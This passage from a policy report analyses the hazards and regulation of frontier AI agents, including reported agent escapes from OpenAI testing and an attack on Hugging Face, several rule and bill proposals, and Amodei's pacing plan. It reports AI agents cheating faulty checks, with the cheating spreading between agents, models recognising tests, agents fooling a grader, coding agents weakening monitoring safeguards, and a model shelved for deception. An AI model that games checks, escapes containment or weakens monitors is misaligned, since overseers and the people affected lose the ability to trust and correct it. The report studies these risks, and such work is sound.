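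Even a complete list of escapes would not give the probability of harm, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many times the company ran its agents. Eighty escapes would be a rate of 1% in 8,000 runs but 0.001% in 8 million. The rate may be lower for released products than in testing, since OpenAI removes some protections from models during tests, according to the complaint. A company that searches its records carefully will also find more escapes than one that doesn't, so a low count from a competitor would be weak evidence that its agents escape less often.

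The broadest review of the evidence is *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The contributors had full discretion over its content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). It came out on 3 February, five months before the attack on Hugging Face, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. AI Governance Tracker's summary of the findings, also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026*, lists crime and fraud using AI as an established risk. "Established" here means that investigators have documented many cases, which does not show how often agents commit fraud.

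*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from a meeting of researchers in May, reports that AI safety incidents have affected millions of users. A regulator would also need to know how badly the incidents hurt people.

### What tests miss

Developers can test an agent far more times than a drug company can test a drug. If an agent fails in one task out of 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. Software developers can often afford that many runs, whereas a clinical trial with 30,000 participants would be very large. The calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same in tests as in use.

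That assumption is increasingly doubtful. Several system cards, the reports developers publish on a new model's abilities and risks, describe signs that models can detect when they are being evaluated. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the International AI Safety Report also found that models are learning to distinguish tests from real use, which makes tests less reliable.

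Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 2% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. The developer will measure a failure rate of 0.4%, a fifth of the true rate. Running more of the same tests will make this estimate more precise but won't bring it closer to 2%.

Developers cannot ethically test whether a model helps people build biological weapons by letting volunteers try to build one, so they use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory methods. These can mislead, as tumour shrinkage did with Zepzelca. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos 5.2 model had not crossed the company's higher risk threshold for biology. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card, agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. The doubt seems reasonable, since a model that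 falls just short of a threshold gives little indication of how far the next one will exceed it.

BISI also reports that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse. This figure is the share of tools that could help someone do harm, and it doesn't measure how many people would try to misuse them or how many would succeed.

Outsiders often can't check a developer's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

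### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent that behaves well alone may behave badly in a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on programming problems. Each problem came with automatic checks, including a faulty one that correct code always failed. The instructions prohibited tailoring code to the checks. Agents could act honestly by reporting the fault or submitting correct code that failed, or they could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the faulty check required.

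| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |
| A teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 94% |

Rejecting cheats did not stop them from spreading while the code remained in the shared record. The reviewer rejected 171 of the 172 cheats it read, yet a third of the agents who then saw one cheated too. Even with nothing to copy, agents cheated more often when they read a sentence explaining that code passing the visible checks would be accepted. Of the 68 agents who read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 who did not read it.

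Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% when they stayed silent. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

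How often an agent cheats also depends on the model. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty check in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. That is a good result, but 84 clean runs are still compatible with a true cheating rate of about 3.5%. The percentages cannot be applied to ordinary office work, because all the tasks were programming problems with a known fault and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The experiments do show that a regulator could test a single agent, find that it cheats 7% of the time, and approve it for use in a team where it cheats almost every time.

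Something similar seems to have happened outside the laboratory. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used a message board in the July attack, according to the complaint cited in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concludes that bad behaviour appears to have spread through such a board, but that the strength of the effect is unclear. An agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so some agents might have misbehaved without it.

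### Whether anyone notices in time

OpenAI maintains that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. The complaint alleges that the company had ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents were escaping. If so, the victim had to catch the failure, as borrowers and patients must when software wrongly refuses them, even though OpenAI could have monitored its own tests.

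Agents can also act faster than people can check them. In a Google DeepMind study of 100 agents working on mathematical proofs, one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader. According to tbreak, a technology site, the agents had by then solved 37 problems without cheating, and the trick helped them clear the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected by warning others, filing complaints or refusing to take part, but they could not stop the cheating. By contrast, the Cooperative AI Foundation found no evidence that any of OpenAI's agents tried to report the others, so a firm can't rely on its agents to report each other.

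Software monitors could keep up with agents, but agents may interfere with the monitors. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in an incident report published in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour.

OpenAI was able to act quickly once it knew about the July incidents. On 20 July it temporarily shut down a service used for training, and it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August, after preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted where that model could run. The computing power used for Astra-class models in this kind of training fell by 59% the following week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so the total amount of training did not fall much.

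### What can be undone

Some of the main hazards are much easier to reverse than others. The table's entries on noticing and undoing harm are judgments based on how each kind of harm works, because nobody has systematically measured either for agents.

| Hazard | When someone would notice | Whether anyone can undo it | Evidence on frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusal of a loan or treatment | Often never | Usually, if the person still needs it | Partial, mostly from insurance appeals |
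| Deleted database | Probably within hours | Yes, with a recent backup | No reliable rate for agents |
| Fraudulent payment | Within hours or weeks | Sometimes, if the bank can stop the money | Fraud is well documented, but not the rate for agents |
| Stolen model | Possibly never | No | No reliable public rate |
| Help with a weapon | Possibly only after an attack | No | Substitute tests and expert judgment |

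Operators can make the second and third hazards much less serious. If an agent deletes a database that the company backs up every night, the company loses at most a day's data, but it may lose everything if the agent can also delete the backups. A bank could hold an agent's payments to new recipients for a day. The delay would give someone time to cancel a mistake, as the slow selling algorithm did at Citigroup.

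Wrong refusals become harder to correct when they accumulate. If an agent wrongly refuses loans to 50 people a day and the lender discovers this after six months, the lender will have about 9,000 cases to reopen. Some of those people will have lost the home they wanted to buy, and a late approval won't get it back.

A developer can shut down its own service, but it can't switch off a stolen copy of its model on someone else's computers. The thief can keep copying the model and may be able to remove its safeguards. Nobody can make a person forget dangerous instructions a model has given them, either. For these two hazards, monitoring helps only if it blocks the theft before it happens or the answer before the user sees it.

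### Experts who disagree about the danger

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that faster AI progress was creating new dangers. He called for mandatory safety rules and for companies to slow down voluntarily, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

Mowshowitz goes further in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). He is concerned about recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help. He cites METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, and thinks a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. If it happens that quickly, he considers human extinction likely. METR's uncertainty range runs from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, so a year of progress at the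 old rate might now take four to nine months. The estimate covers only the speed of progress, so Mowshowitz's view that extinction would be likely rests on his own argument.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that such forecasts greatly exaggerate what agents can do. He compared benchmark-based estimates of the longest task a model can finish 80% of the time with data from real work at OpenAI and Google. The benchmark estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The kinds of tasks that staff choose to delegate may explain part of the gap, but the gap is too large to dismiss. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor likewise told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks.

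Naam's evidence weakens the case that self-improvement is imminent, because research involves long, messy projects. It is less reassuring about fraud and break-ins, because an agent can send a fraudulent payment in seconds, and the attack on Hugging Face took two and a half days with many agents sharing the work.

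## Rules enacted and proposed for frontier AI agents

Most of the law that applies to AI agents predates them. The EU and British rules on automated decisions are written for software that takes in facts about a person and produces a result. An agent may take dozens of steps, and even its operator may struggle to say which one was the decision.

### An agent that lets a flat

Suppose a letting agency in Leeds uses an AI agent to find a tenant, and 40 people apply. The agent asks them for payslips and references, turns down 30 who seem unable to afford the rent, ranks the other 10, negotiates with the top three and signs a tenancy with one of them.

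Signing the tenancy is clearly a decision with legal effects. Turning down the 30 applicants probably counts too, although the letting agency could argue that losing one flat among hundreds is not serious enough. The ranking matters most if it settles the outcome, for example because the manager always picks the first name. Haggling is harder to classify. If the agent works out from an applicant's emails that she has to move within a week and asks her for £50 a month more than the others, she pays an extra £600 a year and may never find out.

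The agent can also refuse people without assessing them. If it stops reading emails once it has found a suitable tenant, the applicants whose emails it didn't read lose the flat, and its records contain no reasons the letting agency could give them.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published a report on agentic AI in January 2026. The ICO warned that agents can automate much more complex decisions than earlier software and so trigger the stricter rules on automated decisions, according to WiredGov's *New ICO ‘Tech Futures’ report on agentic AI*. It plans to update its guidance on such decisions. An agent with access to a whole mailbox will come across applicants' health details, and Britain still bans most solely automated decisions that rely on such data.

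The letting agency, the firm that built the agent and the developer of the underlying model may share responsibility for the agent. Data protection law puts most duties on the "controller", which decides why and how to use personal data, and fewer on a "processor", which follows the controller's instructions. The ICO expects the two to be harder to tell apart when several companies supply parts of an agent. But the letting agency cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the software. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) quotes the ICO's view that "AI agency does not mean the removal of human, and therefore organisational, responsibility".

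According to Inside Privacy, the ICO also doubts that end users can always govern these systems themselves, so suppliers may have to build in controls before selling them. That seems right for the flat, because the letting agency cannot retrain the model, but the supplier could make the agent stop and ask a manager before it refuses anyone.

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents. Its strictest duties, short of a ban, apply to systems intended for listed "high-risk" uses. One of these is judging whether people are creditworthy, which the law's preamble says can determine their access to housing. An agent that checks whether applicants can pay the rent is therefore probably high-risk, while one that only arranges viewings is not. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on classifying systems, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

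A supplier of a general-purpose agent can forbid high-risk uses in its instructions. If a letting agency in Dublin used the agent to screen tenants anyway, the AI Act would treat the agency as the system's provider and make it responsible for risk management and technical documentation. A small firm could hardly document a model whose inner workings it has never seen.

### Bans on uses and bans on abilities

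Article 5 of the AI Act has banned eight practices since February 2025, including social scoring, harmful manipulation and most attempts to infer the emotions of employees or pupils. Companies that break these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In July 2026 the EU amended the act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is separate from the proposal to rewrite the GDPR's Article 22. The omnibus added two bans, which took effect on 2 December. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, they cover AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

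These AI Act bans depend on how a system is used, not on how capable or independent it is. An agent that rejected applicants for unrelated behaviour on social media, for example, might break the ban on social scoring.

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but Congress has not passed it. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. A second definition covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Offenders could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

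The bill would also permanently ban any system with even one "precursor" trait, meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. These traits include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Development of other advanced AI would stop until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it.

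It is hard to tell which systems the bill would ban. One precursor trait is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) notes that the sponsors' press release describes today's models as able to automate research and hack into computers. By that description, the bill would outlaw systems that the leading companies already run. It also covers anyone who possesses or funds such a system, so it could apply to a university that had downloaded a model with a precursor trait.

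The sponsors may want this, since they think the companies are losing control. But Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI systems, though a ban on the ability to deceive could cover nearly every chatbot, because any model that can write fiction can write a lie. The bill's criminal penalties also apply to reckless violations, so a developer unsure whether its model had one of the traits would be taking a serious risk. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, told Roll Call it wanted "a more measured approach".

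Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement. When an interviewer asked him how such a ban would work, he pointed to the larger bill, which uses the term once and does not define it. In September, Representative Ro Khanna announced a broader bill that would temporarily ban recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026).

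A definition would have to pick a point on a scale. Suppose agents write 95% of the code at one company, but people choose every experiment. At a second company, people write half of the code, but agents choose the experiments. A law based on how much code agents write would ban the first company's research, while a law based on who chooses the experiments would ban the second's. Legislators could instead require a named person to approve every training run. Compliance would be easy to check, but that person might approve each run as quickly as Cigna's doctors signed refusals.

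### Duties to publish, test and report

Several governments have passed rules requiring developers of the most capable models to adopt safeguards. California was the first American state to do so, with SB 53, and New York followed with the RAISE Act. The EU has separate duties for powerful general-purpose models and for high-risk systems.

| Rule | In force | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
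| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU duties for the most capable general-purpose models | August 2025 | Test models, reduce serious risks, secure models against theft, report serious incidents | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
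| EU duties for high-risk systems | December 2027 for listed uses, 2028 for products | Manage risks, keep records, design for human oversight | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |

Illinois has passed a law that adds audits. These could matter because California's SB 53 lets a developer write its own safety framework and mainly requires it to publish and follow that framework. A developer with a weak framework can therefore comply fully. SB 53 also doesn't require state approval before a developer trains or releases a model.

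SB 53 defines frontier models as those trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Regulators can check both numbers far more easily than whether a model can deceive people, but the definition excludes dangerous models trained with slightly fewer operations.

SB 53's definition of a reportable incident also leaves a gap for agents. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. If agents escape from a test and break into another company's computers without hurting anyone, the developer may not have to report it, unless the agents deceived the developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The EU's code of practice covers this case better. Developers who follow this voluntary July 2025 document to show that they comply with the AI Act commit to reporting a serious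 cybersecurity breach involving the model within five days, even if no one is hurt.

The American penalties are small. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to the heavier Californian duties, though a company could commit several violations. The EU could fine a developer with annual revenue of €10 billion €300 million.

Regulators have had little time to enforce these rules. New York's law and the EU's high-risk duties have not taken effect, and the European Commission has been able to fine model developers only since August 2026. In its lawsuit over OpenAI's escaped agents, California seeks civil penalties and an injunction. The injunction could matter more, because a court could order OpenAI to change how it runs its tests.

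The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems nine days before the first large group was due to begin, giving companies up to 16 more months, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools*. The duties for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, now start on 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amending law gives the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a larger role in enforcement. Until the duties begin, an applicant rejected by an agent in the EU has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

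In 2021 the Commission estimated that the supplier of a typical high-risk system priced at €170,000 would spend €6,000–7,000 on compliance and another €3,000–7,500 on verification, together 5–9% of the price. It estimated that a user would spend €5,000–8,000 a year on human oversight. These forecasts predate companies' wide use of agents, and overseeing an agent may cost more. Someone overseeing the letting agent would have to read emails, a ranking and a negotiation, rather than the single score per applicant that a scoring tool produces.

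In the US Congress, a bipartisan draft from June 2026 would block state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. In exchange, the largest developers would face audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The audits would be stricter than anything in SB 53, but if Congress later weakened them, states could not impose their own requirements to compensate until the three years ended.

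### OpenAI's own gate

Developers can also withhold their own models. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model follows its developers' intentions. Reuters reported the decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, which had found that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

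OpenAI's decision is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a release because of a safety test, but weaker evidence that voluntary gates are enough. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided how to respond, and it could have decided differently if a competitor had been about to launch. A company can also use a shelved model internally, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing.

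The leading AI companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House on 29 September, promising to police themselves. VandeHei and Allen (2026) note in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that no new laws have followed.

### Amodei's mixed design

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants the law to govern what the accord leaves to the companies. In his 30 November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a release, internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to wait before using a much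 stronger model to improve the next one.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter by a former Goldman Sachs analyst, compares the evaluators to bank examiners and calls the power to block training "something close to a license". That may overstate the power, since a company that needs a licence has to wait for approval. Under Amodei's wording, the government can block training, but a company could apparently proceed if an overworked agency did nothing, as chemical companies could before 2016. A law would have to settle whether companies must wait for approval. The essay's principles can be read either way for models that cross a capability threshold, since somebody must show that their safety has improved enough.

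The waiting period is a true but temporary prohibition. It would last 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it. The company could still use the model for other purposes during that time, so it would learn how the model behaves before using it to help build its successor. OpenAI took days to discover the attack on Hugging Face, so two or three months should be enough to notice failures of that kind. That period might not be long enough to expose a model that behaves well while it detects that evaluators are watching.

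Amodei recognises that recursive self-improvement is hard to define, calling it "a broad spectrum of activities". But the waiting period would not solve this problem, because it would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could release a series of small upgrades and argue that none was significant.

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and opposes letting companies use compliance as a defence against lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points. The second point fits Rogers's finding that medical device makers seem to have become more careful after they lost that defence.

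On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI's abilities may exceed those of people. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing the next limit, so the proposal assigns the burden of proof more clearly than Amodei does. But according to Parekh, it gives government no role and has no means of enforcement.

### Too strict, too weak or aimed at the wrong target

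David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would protect large companies from smaller rivals. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote in a post quoted by VandeHei and Allen. He also argued that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

The general point about fixed costs is well supported, since far more new firms entered the market when the FDA moved medical devices to lighter review. It is less convincing against this plan, which Parekh explains would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A firm that adapts a small model for an insurer would be exempt. A start-up trying to catch up with Anthropic would have to pay for assessments and evaluators, but the waiting period might hardly affect it, because a model that only matches existing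 ones is not significantly more capable. The exemption also carries a risk because, as safety advocates point out, people can download small models and remove their guardrails.

Other critics think the plan is far too weak. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate a slowdown with China. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) also argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China.

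Lifland's group modelled how long each measure would delay dangerous capabilities. Anthropic has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and the group estimates a median delay of only two to three days from this, though it thinks that figure is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, so the company can start the postponed run with better methods. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again to every new model.

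| Waiting period for each new model | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. The estimates are medians from very wide ranges, and the second row is based on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The estimates also measure only time. Anthropic postponed its training run to improve security and alignment, and the delay could be worth more than three days if it uses the six weeks well.

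The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that dangerous AI is six generations of models away once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would then total 12 weeks.

Lifland and Amodei also disagree about what a regulator should limit. Lifland would cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Amodei prefers to block models that reach a capability threshold without being safe enough for that level, because this rewards companies for making their models safer. His approach is better if regulators can tell how safe a model is, but a cap is more reliable if models can recognise tests and behave better in them, since inspectors can check compliance by counting chips.

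In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They think people and organisations will adapt slowly, and that this will determine the pace of AI's effects more than the technology's abilities will. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence.

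For agents, resilience could mean protected backups, delayed payments and hospitals that can work while their computers are down. These measures help no matter who is behind the agent, even if it is a foreign company or a thief with a stolen model, whom neither kind of rule can easily reach. They help less against a weapon that kills people before anyone notices the attack. They also cost money, which a hospital has to pay even though an AI developer created the risk.
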